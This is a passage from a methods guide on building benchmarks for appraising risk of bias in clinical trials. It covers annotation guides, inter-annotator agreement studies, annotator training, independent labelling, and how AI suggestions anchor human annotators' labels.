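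RoBuster's annotators had to search some sections before others, and for most questions they used tables and flow charts only as a last resort. The rule was made because older software lost the layout when it converted a PDF to text, but it steers annotators away from where a trial report usually gives its dropout numbers most clearly. Annotators also need to see what investigators had planned in order to judge whether they picked their best-looking result. RoBuster paired trials with their registry entries where these existed, but Dhrangadhariya regrets not attaching the full protocols and analysis plans as well.

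**Assumptions about gaps.** Trial reports leave things out, and the guide should say what annotators may infer. D'Souza and colleagues wrote down their assumptions and the effect of each on the rating:

| Question | Rule in their review | Effect on the domain rating |
|---|---|---|
| Were there deviations because of the trial context? | "Probably no" unless the report suggests otherwise | Low risk is possible, where "no information" would give some concerns |
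| Is there evidence that missing data did not bias the result? | "Yes" if investigators counted missing people as relapsed; "no" if they used multiple imputation | "Yes" allows low risk; "no" leads to high risk |
| Could measurement have differed between groups? | "Yes" if people reported their own substance use and only the treatment group had been monitoring it | High risk is possible, where "no information" would give some concerns |

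The second rule depends on knowledge of addiction. People who drop out of addiction trials have often started drinking or using drugs again, so counting them as relapsed is reasonable. The same method would need a different justification in a trial of treatments for back pain. D'Souza and colleagues say that the choice depends on the review and that no general rule exists.

Writing rules down also makes mistakes easier to find. A fourth rule tells assessors to assume that therapists with an active role in delivering treatment knew who was getting which one. D'Souza and colleagues mistakenly say this answer rules out a low-risk rating for the domain. The official table still allows that rating if no deviations arose and the analysis was appropriate, and their own rule about deviations relies on this. LogiMed-RoB's rules seem to contain the same error.

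### Three kinds of missing answer

A guide should give separate options for three situations that annotators easily confuse.

| Option | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No information | The report says too little for even a "probably" | Nothing in the report or the circumstances of a small trial indicates how staff concealed the allocation sequence |
| Not reported | The report omits something it ought to contain | The report gives no dates for recruitment |
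| Not applicable | The question does not arise | A question about how blinding worked, in a trial without blinding |

In RoB 2, the effect of a "no information" answer depends on the question. Higgins and colleagues explain that a lack of information counts as no sign of a problem if the question is about such signs, but it is a reason for concern if the question is about something investigators normally report, such as how many participants they lost.

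The RoBuster project recorded "no information" whenever an annotator highlighted no text for a question. That label could mean that the annotator had searched and found nothing, that the question did not apply, or that the annotator had overlooked a relevant passage. The two annotators disagreed on about a third of their answers, and in 82.85% of those disagreements one had given an answer while the other had "no information". Many of these disagreements may come from differences in highlighting rather than in judgement.

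The blanks also inflate agreement. On the question about evidence that missing data did not bias the result, the annotators gave the same answer, "no information", for all nine trials. The official tool does not offer that option for this question. An assessor who finds no such evidence should answer "no" or "probably no", and one who has already found the data nearly complete should answer "not applicable". Requiring annotators to choose an option even when they highlighted nothing would have separated these cases.

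RCTBench, a benchmark on whether trial reports follow the CONSORT guideline, labels omissions separately from items that don't apply. He, Bian and colleagues had ten methodologists check 150 trials against 37 items each for *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025). Two of them labelled each report as compliant, non-compliant or not applicable on every item, and a senior methodologist settled their differences. About 70% of the 5,550 labels are "compliant", and about 15% fall in each of the other categories. "Non-compliant" covers both missing and inadequate reporting, so the benchmark can't show which of the two a model failed to spot.

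The 16 models that He and colleagues tested often confused the two smaller categories, "non-compliant" and "not applicable". If a report didn't mention changes to the trial's methods, models typically answered "not applicable", as if there had been none. The correct answer in the key is "non-compliant", because readers can't tell whether the investigators made no changes or failed to mention them. That convention is defensible, but so is the view that a trial without changes has nothing to report. A model must be told which convention the annotators followed before its answer can count as an error of appraisal. Models also made mistakes that no convention explains, such as treating a description of how investigators generated the random sequence as proof that they had concealed it. These results come from 2025 models, and current ones may do better.

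### What RoBuster's guide achieved

RoBuster's guide has 27 "visual placards", flow charts that lead annotators through the 22 signalling questions. Two experts labelled nine of the 41 trials using a draft of the guide, and the team used their disagreements to refine it. One of the two then labelled the other 32 trials alone. The published figures therefore measure agreement between annotators using the draft, and nobody measured agreement between annotators using the final version.

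Average agreement on highlighted text, measured by F1, was 10.9% before the placards and 28.0% with them. The figures come from different trials, ten in the earlier pilot and nine new ones, so some of the difference may be due to the trials. Five questions account for just over three quarters of the net gain. The largest increase, from 20.4% to 90.9%, was on the question of whether differences between the groups at the start suggested a problem with randomisation. The placard's instruction for this question is to highlight the entire table of patient characteristics, which nearly guarantees high agreement.

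Other gains are more relevant to appraisal. Before the placards, some annotators marked the phrase "randomised controlled trial" as evidence that the allocation sequence was random, without checking how the investigators produced it. The placard requires the marked text to describe the method, and agreement on which text to mark rose from 24.4% to 55.0%.

Text agreement was still zero on 11 of the 22 questions. Nine had been at zero before, and two had fallen from about 6%. Several concern things that reports rarely discuss, such as whether missing outcomes depended on their true values. Annotators were instructed to highlight the description of the outcome as a basis for that judgement, but one didn't, so the zero on that question is partly a training failure.

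Dhrangadhariya gives no earlier figures for agreement on the answers, so it's unclear from the study whether the placards improved agreement. With the 95% threshold in place, the annotators gave the same answer about completeness on eight of nine trials. They agreed on only two of the nine when asked about differences in measurement between the groups, and also on only two when asked whether the analysis followed a plan made in advance.

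### RoB 2 with and without a written guide

Experienced reviewers who have only the official guidance can disagree badly. In Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, four raters with substantial experience of systematic reviews assessed the primary outcome of 70 trials. Their agreement on the overall rating, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.45 for the randomisation process to 0.04 for deviations from treatment in trials assessed for the effect of assignment.

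*Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, a preliminary report on the same project by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, adds that the raters did no calibration exercise. They had agreed beforehand on the outcome and effect of interest for each trial, so the low kappa doesn't come from rating different things. For the first 30 trials, the report gives a kappa of 0.27 and an average of 34 minutes per assessment. The average over all 70 trials was 28 minutes, so the last 40 took about 23.5 minutes each. The raters got faster with practice, but their agreement seems to have fallen, so practice without feedback apparently didn't make them agree more.

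*Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool* by Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) describes a later study that added the missing practice and written instructions. Four raters worked on a review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis, which had 80 results from 16 trials. They tried RoB 2 on five trials, discussed their assessments, and wrote an implementation document with instructions for answering each signalling question in that review. This preparation took about 40 hours.

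| Stage | Trials | Kappa for overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 5 | −0.15 |
| With the document, first trials | 5 | 0.11 |
| With the document, remaining trials | 11 | 0.42 |

The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. Since the review had 16 trials, the first five in the second stage are presumably the ones from the calibration exercise. On those, agreement rose only from below chance to slightly above it, even though the raters had already discussed them. The much higher figure of 0.42 comes from other trials, which may have been easier. The raters had also gained experience by then, and no comparison group worked without the document. The study therefore supports writing a specific guide, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the document. An earlier paper on the original Cochrane tool, *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool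 for assessing the risk of bias*, cites another study in which reliability was better with guidance written for the review.

Builders who adopt this approach should plan for disagreement among annotators. Four experienced people using a custom guide reached an agreement score of 0.42, which is too low for a benchmark to rely on any one of them for its answer key.

### A randomised experiment on training

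Only one of these studies assigned raters to training at random. In *Effect of standardized training*, Da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) recruited four doctoral students of physical therapy who had never assessed risk of bias. All four heard an hour-long lecture on the biases. Two also received an article on the tool and a chapter of Cochrane's handbook as optional reading. The other two received written decision rules, discussed them with an experienced rater, and practised on ten articles. The trainer reviewed their answers after the fifth and tenth articles. Their training took about eight hours in total.

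The students then assessed 56 trials of physical therapy for knee osteoarthritis with the original Cochrane tool, on which each item is low, unclear or high risk. Two experienced raters assessed the same trials and reached a consensus, which served as the reference. Da Costa and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for six items:

| Comparison | Lecture only | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| The two students in a group with each other | 0 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
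| The group's consensus with the experienced raters' consensus | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

These kappas are somewhat generous, because a near miss such as "low" against "unclear" earned 80% of full credit.

Training affected agreement within pairs much more than agreement with the reference, partly because the two measures use different labels. Agreement within pairs is based on the students' first-pass labels, while agreement with the reference is based on the consensus labels each pair reached after discussing its disagreements. Discussion let the students who had only heard the lecture correct individual mistakes, so their consensus could come close to the reference even though they had often disagreed at first. The trained students had almost no disagreements to discuss, and discussion was unlikely to reveal a mistake they shared.

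Blinding of outcome assessors is the clearest case. The two trained students never disagreed with each other on this item in 56 trials, but their agreement with the experienced raters was only 0.41. Da Costa and colleagues don't explain why. The students and the experienced raters may have consistently differed over who the assessor was. The trials measured patient-reported pain, so a rater could count the patient as the assessor or look for a member of staff who handled the questionnaire. If both students consistently applied the same reading, they would agree perfectly with each other.

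With only two students per group, the experiment can't separate the effect of training from differences in the students' abilities. If two of the four were more careful, they had a one in six chance of both being assigned to the training group. The study reports p-values as low as 0.001, but these were calculated using the 56 trials as the sample. They support conclusions about how these four students would rate other trials, but are little evidence of how other students would respond to the same training. All four also guessed correctly which group they were in, which could have discouraged the pair that got less training. Da Costa and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one.

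The reference also favoured the trained students. The experienced raters used the same written rules as the training group, and one of them was the trainer. Agreement with the reference therefore partly measures how well the trainer passed on the rules. The results don't include agreement between the two experienced raters before their discussion, so it is unclear how much room the students had to improve.

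### Staged training and a small pilot

Training and piloting differed between two datasets about peer review. Their annotators judged reviewers' comments on papers, which is similar to appraising evidence but not the same task.

*When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) describes RevCI, a dataset of contradictions between peer reviews, for which six doctoral students in machine learning were recruited. The students read two reviews of the same paper, highlighted statements that could hardly both be true, and scored each contradiction from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). Their training began with a reference set of 75 pairs of reviews. Two experts, each with more than ten years in scientific publishing, labelled these pairs independently and then reconciled their labels.

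In the first phase, each student labelled 25 pairs of reviews alone. The experts went through the results with them, looking for systematic errors, and the team revised the guidelines. Two more phases followed with new pairs. By the third, most students found at least 70% of the contradictions the experts had found, marking the right passages and giving the right score. During the main work, the experts kept checking labels and decided uncertain cases. Each pair took 30 to 40 minutes, and nobody could annotate for more than six hours a day.

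Kappa for the severity scores was 0.64 over four categories, where a score of 0 meant no real contradiction. By category, it was 0.81 for no contradiction, 0.72 for strong contradictions and only 0.47 for mild ones. The guide defined mild contradictions and gave an example, so the remaining disagreement probably reflects hedged language that is hard to place on any scale. For example, one reviewer called an evaluation "a good start" while another praised it as extensive, and some annotators saw no contradiction. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa from before the training, so it is unclear from these figures how much its three phases helped.

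CLAIMCHECK's builders ran a smaller pilot. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, asked annotators to find criticisms in reviews of rejected machine learning papers, link them to the claims they disputed, and classify them. Six annotators tried the first step on five papers, each with one review. Their average F1 on the highlighted criticisms was 52.4%, counting passages with similar wording as partial matches. Five of them then tried the classification, where Krippendorff's alpha varied greatly between labels:

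| Label | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.78 |
| Related work | 0.52 |
| Insufficient evidence | 0.45 |
| Contradictory evidence | 0.18 |
| Clarity | 0.00 |

Alpha was also below 0.2 for the annotators' ratings of whether the criticism was well founded and how subjective it was. All the annotators had co-written the paper and developed the categories together, so newcomers would probably have agreed even less.

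Ou and colleagues interpret the variation as typical of real reviewers. That may be true of judgments about whether a criticism is well founded, but a better guide could have fixed the disagreement about clarity. Reviewers often write that it is "unclear" whether a method differs from earlier ones, which is a complaint about novelty. A single rule to classify complaints by their substance would cover such cases. The paper describes no second pilot to test such a rule. In the main round, each of the 60 reviews had only one annotator, so the published dataset has no second labels to show where the confusion continued.

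### Who counts as an expert

Appraisal requires knowledge of research methods, but some questions also require knowledge of the disease. The raters in Minozzi's 2020 study were experienced in systematic reviews but named poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter as one of their main difficulties. RCTBench's methodologists covered trials from 38 disciplines, far more than any of them could know well. Subject knowledge matters less for checking whether a report contains an item than for judging whether a missing outcome is likely to have biased a result. RoBuster, by contrast, limited its trials to physiotherapy and rehabilitation because its volunteer experts came from those fields.

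An annotator doesn't need to know about knee osteoarthritis to judge how a computer generated the allocation sequence. After eight hours of training, da Costa's students reached an agreement of 0.90 with the experienced raters on whether patients were blinded, and students who had only a lecture reached 0.81. But judging whether missing data are likely to depend on the outcome can require knowledge of the condition. Higgins and colleagues point out that in schizophrenia trials, people whose symptoms continue are more likely to drop out. An annotator who doesn't know this may treat the dropouts as random.

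Cochrane suggests that both the methodological and clinical members of a review team take part in a calibration exercise on about three trials, with the reports, protocols and registry entries available from the start. Three trials are enough to reveal misunderstandings but far too few to measure agreement. For a benchmark, the clinical members could also write their knowledge into the guide, as D'Souza and colleagues did with relapse. Methodologists can then apply that knowledge consistently to many trials, and outsiders can see which assumption produced a label.

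### Pass marks, drift and changes to the guide

A pass mark should account for false alarms as well as misses. Kumar's 70% pass mark is a share of the contradictions the experts had found, so a student could reach it while marking many contradictions that weren't there. In evidence appraisal, an annotator could likewise find most of the real flaws by calling nearly every trial flawed.

Short tests also classify people badly. If the pass mark is 70% on 25 independent questions, an annotator needs 18 correct answers. Someone whose long-run accuracy is 60% passes about 15% of the time, someone at 70% passes about half the time, and someone at 80% fails about 11% of the time. Which questions people got wrong is more useful to know than their total score, because a repeated error usually means a rule needs rewriting or explaining.

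Annotators can also drift, meaning their interpretation of the rules changes over weeks or months. Builders can check for this by mixing in items that already have settled labels, without telling annotators which ones they are. These checks usually use few items, so a score can fall by chance. For example, a fall at least as large as from 18 out of 20 to 14 out of 20 would happen about 12% of the time without any drift. A supervisor should therefore read the wrong answers before deciding that the annotator has changed.

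If the guide changes, labels made under the old version may no longer be correct. D'Souza and colleagues kept a record of their decisions and revisited earlier assessments when a team discussion changed a decision. A builder only needs to recheck the labels that a change could affect. The 95% threshold that RoBuster's team introduced affected only the missing-data questions. All four questions in that domain needed checking, because the answer to the first decides whether the other three apply. Storing the version of the guide with each label makes the affected labels easy to find.

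Agreement figures should come from items that annotators labelled after the last change to the instructions and had not discussed. Minozzi and colleagues did well to report their first five trials separately from the other 11. A single figure for all 16 would have combined trials that the raters had probably used to write the rules with trials used to test those rules.

### Conventions and correct answers

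Training may raise agreement merely by teaching everyone one team's habits, and the experiment by da Costa and colleagues supports this objection. According to its protocol, *Effect of standardized training* (da Costa, Resta and colleagues, 2014), the written rules included dropout thresholds based partly on the researchers' own experience. The students who only heard the lecture had never seen these thresholds. The largest difference between the groups, 0.52, was on incomplete outcome data, the item to which the thresholds applied.

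The rules also required every trial to blind patients and therapists. Raters using Cochrane's handbook were supposed to consider first whether blinding was necessary for the outcome. The stricter rule was reasonable for trials of self-reported pain, as argued in the protocol, but a student who followed the handbook could disagree with the reference without making a mistake.

Dropout thresholds have weak empirical support. The official RoB 2 guidance mentions a study in which trials that lost more than 20% of participants did not, on average, report different effects from trials that lost fewer. Other studies of missing data found exaggerated effects, understated effects or no difference. Conventions also don't carry over well between teams. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, a study of 109 physical therapy trials, kappa between an outside pair's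 consensus and Cochrane's overall ratings was 0.02.

But the objection is stronger for some rules than for others. "Nearly all" has no exact boundary, so someone has to choose one if annotators are to answer consistently. A 95% threshold does little harm if the guide states it and applies it only where it makes sense. The rule that missing participants have relapsed, however, is a factual claim that could be wrong. A good guide would mark which of its rules are conventions and give evidence for the others.

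Builders can also test a guide by having experienced appraisers who had no part in writing it label a sample of trials with only the official tool. Where their answers differ from those of the trained annotators, the builder can trace the difference to a particular rule and ask whether that rule is justified. In da Costa's experiment, comparing the students' answers with those of such appraisers would have shown whether training made the students more accurate or only brought their answers closer to their trainer's.

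A panel's conventions can also distort the scores of AI systems. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026), a letter to a methods journal, recommends testing models against the consensus of an expert panel that follows a piloted protocol fixed in advance. This would avoid some of the noise in borrowed labels. But a model that hasn't seen the protocol would still lose points for choosing a different reasonable threshold, so it needs the same written rules as the annotators.

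RoBuster's test of GPT-3.5 lacked this step. The prompts included the signalling questions but left out the placards and the outcome the annotators had assessed. On the questions about outcome measurement, the model often discussed the wrong outcome and matched the expert on only about a quarter of answers. Dhrangadhariya acknowledges the problem with the prompts. Some of those mismatches may be real appraisal errors, but the score doesn't separate them from correct answers about a different outcome.

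## Labelling independently before any discussion

After training, the annotators label the real items, each working alone. The main purpose of a second label is to find mistakes. If two people appraise the same trial separately and disagree, at least one of them may be wrong, and someone can look again. Agreement is some evidence that their answer is right, but much weaker evidence if the second person had already seen the first person's answer.

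### What counts as independent

In practice, independence comes down to four rules:

- Annotators can't see each other's labels, highlights or comments.
- Nobody discusses an item until everyone who has to label it has finished.
- Annotators don't look at published appraisals of the trial, or at anything an AI system has written about it.
- The software locks each first-pass label with a time stamp and stores any later change as a separate entry.

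Annotators aren't labelling independently if they share a spreadsheet or work from a PDF that still has someone else's highlights in it. Keeping them from seeing published ratings is hard in medicine, because many trials already have a rating in a Cochrane review and an annotator may come across it while looking for a trial's protocol. When Gandhi and colleagues compared ChatGPT-o3 with human ratings, their masked panel rated 50 trials independently of both the published appraisals and the model.

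Annotators will still have questions about the guide while they work. A project lead can answer a general question, such as whether imputed values count as missing, and send the answer to everyone. But saying how the rule applies to a particular trial would give away a label.

Locking first-pass labels before discussion keeps later corrections from inflating the agreement figure. An annotator who discovers during reconciliation that they misread a table will want to correct the entry, and if the correction overwrites the first-pass label, the record no longer shows the disagreement. A time stamp also lets an outsider confirm that the label was recorded before the discussion.

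Checking someone else's label is a different task from labelling. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022), a study at a public health institute, one researcher assessed each trial first and a second reviewer followed. That order can suit a review team that wants one good rating. But if the second reviewer works from the first's completed form, the number of corrections doesn't measure how often the two would have agreed had they labelled independently.

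### What a second label buys

Suppose two annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of questions. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of questions.

Now suppose the second annotator copies the first on a random half of the questions. They can only disagree on the other half, so disagreement falls to 12.75%. Every error the first annotator makes in the copied half is shared, so shared errors rise to 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2.25% = 8.6%.

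Raw agreement has risen from 74.5% to 87.25%, and kappa from 0.49 to about 0.75 if the answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". Yet each annotator is still wrong 15% of the time, and the errors they share, which comparing their labels can't reveal, have nearly quadrupled.

The damage to the answer key depends on how well the annotators settle their disagreements. If D is the share of questions on which they disagree, and they pick the right answer on a share r of those, then

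share of wrong labels in the key = 15% − (r − 0.5) × D

If the annotators settle 80% of their disagreements correctly (r = 80%), the key is wrong on 7.4% of questions when they work independently and on 11.2% when one copies the other's label half the time. If they settle only 50% correctly, as they would by tossing a coin, the key is wrong on 15% in both cases. A second label therefore improves the key only if the annotators sometimes disagree and settle those disagreements better than chance.

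Annotators can also be wrong on the same questions without copying each other. One cause is difficult text. Suppose a fifth of the questions concern passages so vague that each annotator is wrong half the time, and each is wrong 6.25% of the time on the rest. Another cause is the annotation guide. Suppose a bad rule makes both annotators wrong on 5% of questions, and each makes independent mistakes on 10.5% of the others. In both cases, each annotator is still wrong 15% of the time overall.

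| Situation | Annotators disagree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Second annotator copies half the answers | 12.8% | 8.6% |
| No copying, but a fifth of the questions are hard | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| No copying, but the guide is wrong on 5% of questions | 17.9% | 6.1% |

A benchmark builder can't tell from an 18% disagreement rate whether someone copied, the reports were vague or the guide was wrong. The guide may have been wrong in da Costa's experiment, where the two trained students never disagreed with each other about the blinding of outcome assessors but often differed from the experienced raters.

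In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), two trained researchers independently labelled news articles as left, centre or right. They agreed on 91.7% of the articles (kappa 0.87), but both used "centre" more often than it appeared in the reference labels. Those labels described publishers rather than individual articles, so the researchers may have been right about some centrist articles from partisan outlets, but their high agreement doesn't show whether they were.

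Adding annotators doesn't remove an error they all tend to make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which includes a field experiment on a medical annotation platform, found that the rarity of positive cases biased individual annotators and that this bias carried over to their combined labels. Asking annotators for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and then recalibrating them, worked better. Some flaws in trials are also rare. In the *ROBoto2* dataset, only 35 of 521 reports are rated high-risk for missing outcome data, so annotators may come to expect that the data are fine.

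### AI suggestions in ROBoto2

Labels can also lose their independence when annotators see an AI's suggestions, and if both annotators see the same suggestion, it can affect both at once. *ROBoto2* is the clearest case in risk of bias, because its dataset includes labels made with and without AI suggestions. Five experts assessed 245 trial reports by hand, using Cochrane's spreadsheet. Two of them then assessed another 276 with a web tool. For each signalling question, the tool displayed three passages from the report, plus an answer and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The annotators could keep or change anything.

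The annotators kept 57.6% of the model's answers and 71.3% of its explanations. They kept 65% of the answers on missing outcome data and 48% on selection of the reported result. Their changes to the model's answers reduced the number of trials rated high risk from 101 to 47, out of 276. But the share of answers they kept doesn't measure anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on someone's own judgement, because they would have given many of the same answers without the tool.

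The developers acknowledge that they didn't measure anchoring. They sensibly tested AI models only against the 245 manual assessments, but they also published the other 276, so anyone using the dataset should keep the two groups apart.

Two annotators independently assessed 20 reports with a kappa of 0.40, but both were using the tool. The kappa therefore measures agreement on assisted labels, whereas the models were scored against manual labels, for which the paper gives no agreement figure. If the tool's suggestions led both annotators towards the same answers, their agreement without it would be even lower.

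### Experiments on anchoring

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect directly in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 vaccines and local issues, and chose the themes that applied from a list. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw a language model's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

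| Result for the 200 vaccine excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five workers had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain-text suggestions) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels did not change, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the answer key had moved closer to them. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The theme of basing decisions on data applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts when workers labelled without suggestions, and to 19 when they saw plain-text suggestions.

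The workers who saw suggestions failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they weren't simply careless. They also reported more confidence. They took longer, but that may be because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

An answer key influenced by one model's suggestions may raise other models' scores too. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the unassisted workers' labels but 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the key. If language models tend to label items similarly, leaving the suggesting model out of the evaluation doesn't fully solve the problem.

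A model's score can rise while the answer key gets worse. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, an annotator working alone is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. If the annotator's labels are the key, the model scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%. If the annotator instead accepts the model's answer without thinking on a random half of the questions, the model's score rises to 85.5%, but the key is wrong on 17.5% of questions instead of 15%.

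These participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist suggestions better. Medical studies suggest that expertise doesn't fully protect against them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice didn't eliminate the effect.

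The layout of the form probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. On a prefilled form, agreeing takes no effort. A builder who uses suggestions should at least require labellers to click to accept each one.

### Whether a suggestion helps depends on the key

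Suggestions can also correct mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI classifier. In the assisted session, students recorded their diagnosis and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their diagnosis. The researchers deliberately set the classifier's accuracy at 70%, measured against the diagnoses in the public repository that supplied the images.

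A radiologist and two radiology residents also graded the images, without seeing the repository's labels or the AI's answers. They ended up calling 23 of the 50 indeterminate. The students' changes of mind look different depending on the images and the key:

| Images | Key | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 184 | 59 |
| 23 indeterminate | Repository | 116 | 26 |
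| 27 others | Repository | 68 | 33 |
| 27 others | Radiology panel | 61 | 40 |

The AI helped students three times as often as it harmed them when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. But almost three quarters of the net gain came from images the panel couldn't classify. The classifier was trained on other labels from the same repository, so it steered students towards that repository's conventions on unclear images. The gain on the 27 clear images was only 1.5 percentage points when scored against the panel's labels. The panel is also an imperfect reference, because its members' kappa before discussion was 0.18 on the full five-grade scale.

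The same thing could happen in evidence appraisal. RobotReviewer, a program that suggests risk-of-bias ratings and supporting sentences, learned from Cochrane reviews, according to *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*. An annotator who follows its suggestions may move closer to Cochrane's published ratings without appraising the trial any better.

### The randomised trial by Arno and colleagues

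RobotReviewer was also tested in a randomised trial with working review teams, which Arno, Wallace and colleagues report in *A randomised trial of integrated machine-learning for systematic review 'Risk of bias'*. Two reviewers independently assessed each study with the original Cochrane tool. One of them, chosen at random, got a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in, and the other got a blank form. A third reviewer, who didn't know which was which, made the consensus judgement.

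*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports the results. Seven of the 15 teams finished, assessing 145 studies in total. Machine-assisted assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time and unassisted ones 90.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9.3 percentage points worse with assistance to 6.5 points better, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse. Assistance saved 1.4 minutes on average, but the interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

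This is reasonable evidence that a review team can use RobotReviewer without losing much accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a benchmark builder, because the consensus used to measure accuracy was based on the same two assessments. If both reviewers made the same mistake and the third reviewer accepted it, the trial counted both as accurate. If the third reviewer always sided with one of the two, the accuracy figures imply that the pair disagreed on about 21% of assessments and that the trial could not detect errors in the other 79%.

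The design is worth copying because one label in every pair stays free of AI influence, and the builder can measure anchoring by comparing how often the assisted and unassisted labels match the program's suggestion. Arno, Elliott and colleagues describe an earlier plan for the experiment in *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*. It would have given some studies two unassisted reviewers, so even the consensus labels for those studies would have had no AI input.

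*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing automated methods inside Cochrane reviews, including methods for assessing risk of bias. These tests should provide more evidence.

### The case for assistance

The measured time savings from AI suggestions are small, though speed is the usual argument for using them. *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised user study in which reviewers took 755 seconds per trial with RobotReviewer and 824 without it, a saving of about 8%. They accepted 91% of its ratings unchanged. Current models are far more capable than RobotReviewer, so they may save more. But someone who checks an answer properly still has to read the trial report, and a large saving could mean that annotators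 have stopped reading it.

A better argument is that people miss things. A relevant sentence about dropouts may be in a table footnote or on the last page. The *ROBoto2* annotators reported that the tool let them shift time from the assessment itself to finding evidence, though nobody measured whether the labels improved. The tool also missed evidence. When the developers tested its search method on the manual assessments, the top three passages included the expert's choice only 45.5% of the time. Some of the other passages may have been just as relevant, but annotators using the tool still added paragraphs on 356 questions.

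Some teams want automated help enough to refuse to work without it. Jardim and colleagues planned to compare automation with fully manual assessment, but neither of the two project leaders was willing to include a manual arm.

### Keeping the first label clean

The simplest safeguard is to reveal the suggestion only after the annotator has locked in a label. In Baltay's experiment, students' first answers in the assisted session were 60.4% accurate by the repository's labels, the same as in the session without AI, so knowing that a suggestion was coming doesn't seem to have made them lazier. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI opinion improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came first or second, so delaying the suggestion doesn't necessarily lose its benefit.

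Published reviews have begun to work this way. For *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, two authors independently completed their RoB 2 assessments before reading those by several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The annotator may change the answer after seeing the suggestion, but the change belongs in a separate field. Inter-annotator agreement then comes from the first labels, and the builder can also see what the suggestion did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, gives a formula for numerical estimates such as the percentage of tumour cells in a sample:

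reliance on AI = |final − first| / (|final − AI's answer| + |final − first|)

Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 35% has a reliance of 15/(5 + 15), or 0.75. For yes-or-no labels, the builder can count how often annotators switched when the suggestion contradicted them, and how often a switch turned a correct label into a wrong one. The second count requires an answer key that the suggestions haven't influenced, or it will make the AI look more helpful than it was.

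Locking first saves no time on the first pass, so it only makes sense if the aim is better labels. A builder who needs to save time has other options:

- Give suggestions to only one of the two annotators, chosen at random for each trial.
- Show passages from the report without a suggested answer. This still steers the annotator's attention, so they should have the full report open.
- Use assisted labels for training models and keep a separate, unassisted set for testing them.

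Users of the benchmark need to know which arrangement was used. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a reporting framework for AI-assisted reviews, calls for reporting who reviewed the AI's output, what proportion they checked, whether they worked independently and who made the final decision. AI can also check finished labels for errors, which a later section covers.

### How long one assessment takes

How many independent labels a builder can collect depends on how long each one takes, and reported times vary widely. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 minutes per study for a 21-item reporting checklist. For RoB 2, *Can AI assess literature like experts?* cites an average of 16 minutes among experienced reviewers, and nearly six hours in complex cases. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment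 in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), three reviewers averaged 31.5 minutes (standard deviation 12.9). One review team using the original Cochrane tool took 23 hours and 40 minutes for 16 studies, or about 89 minutes each.

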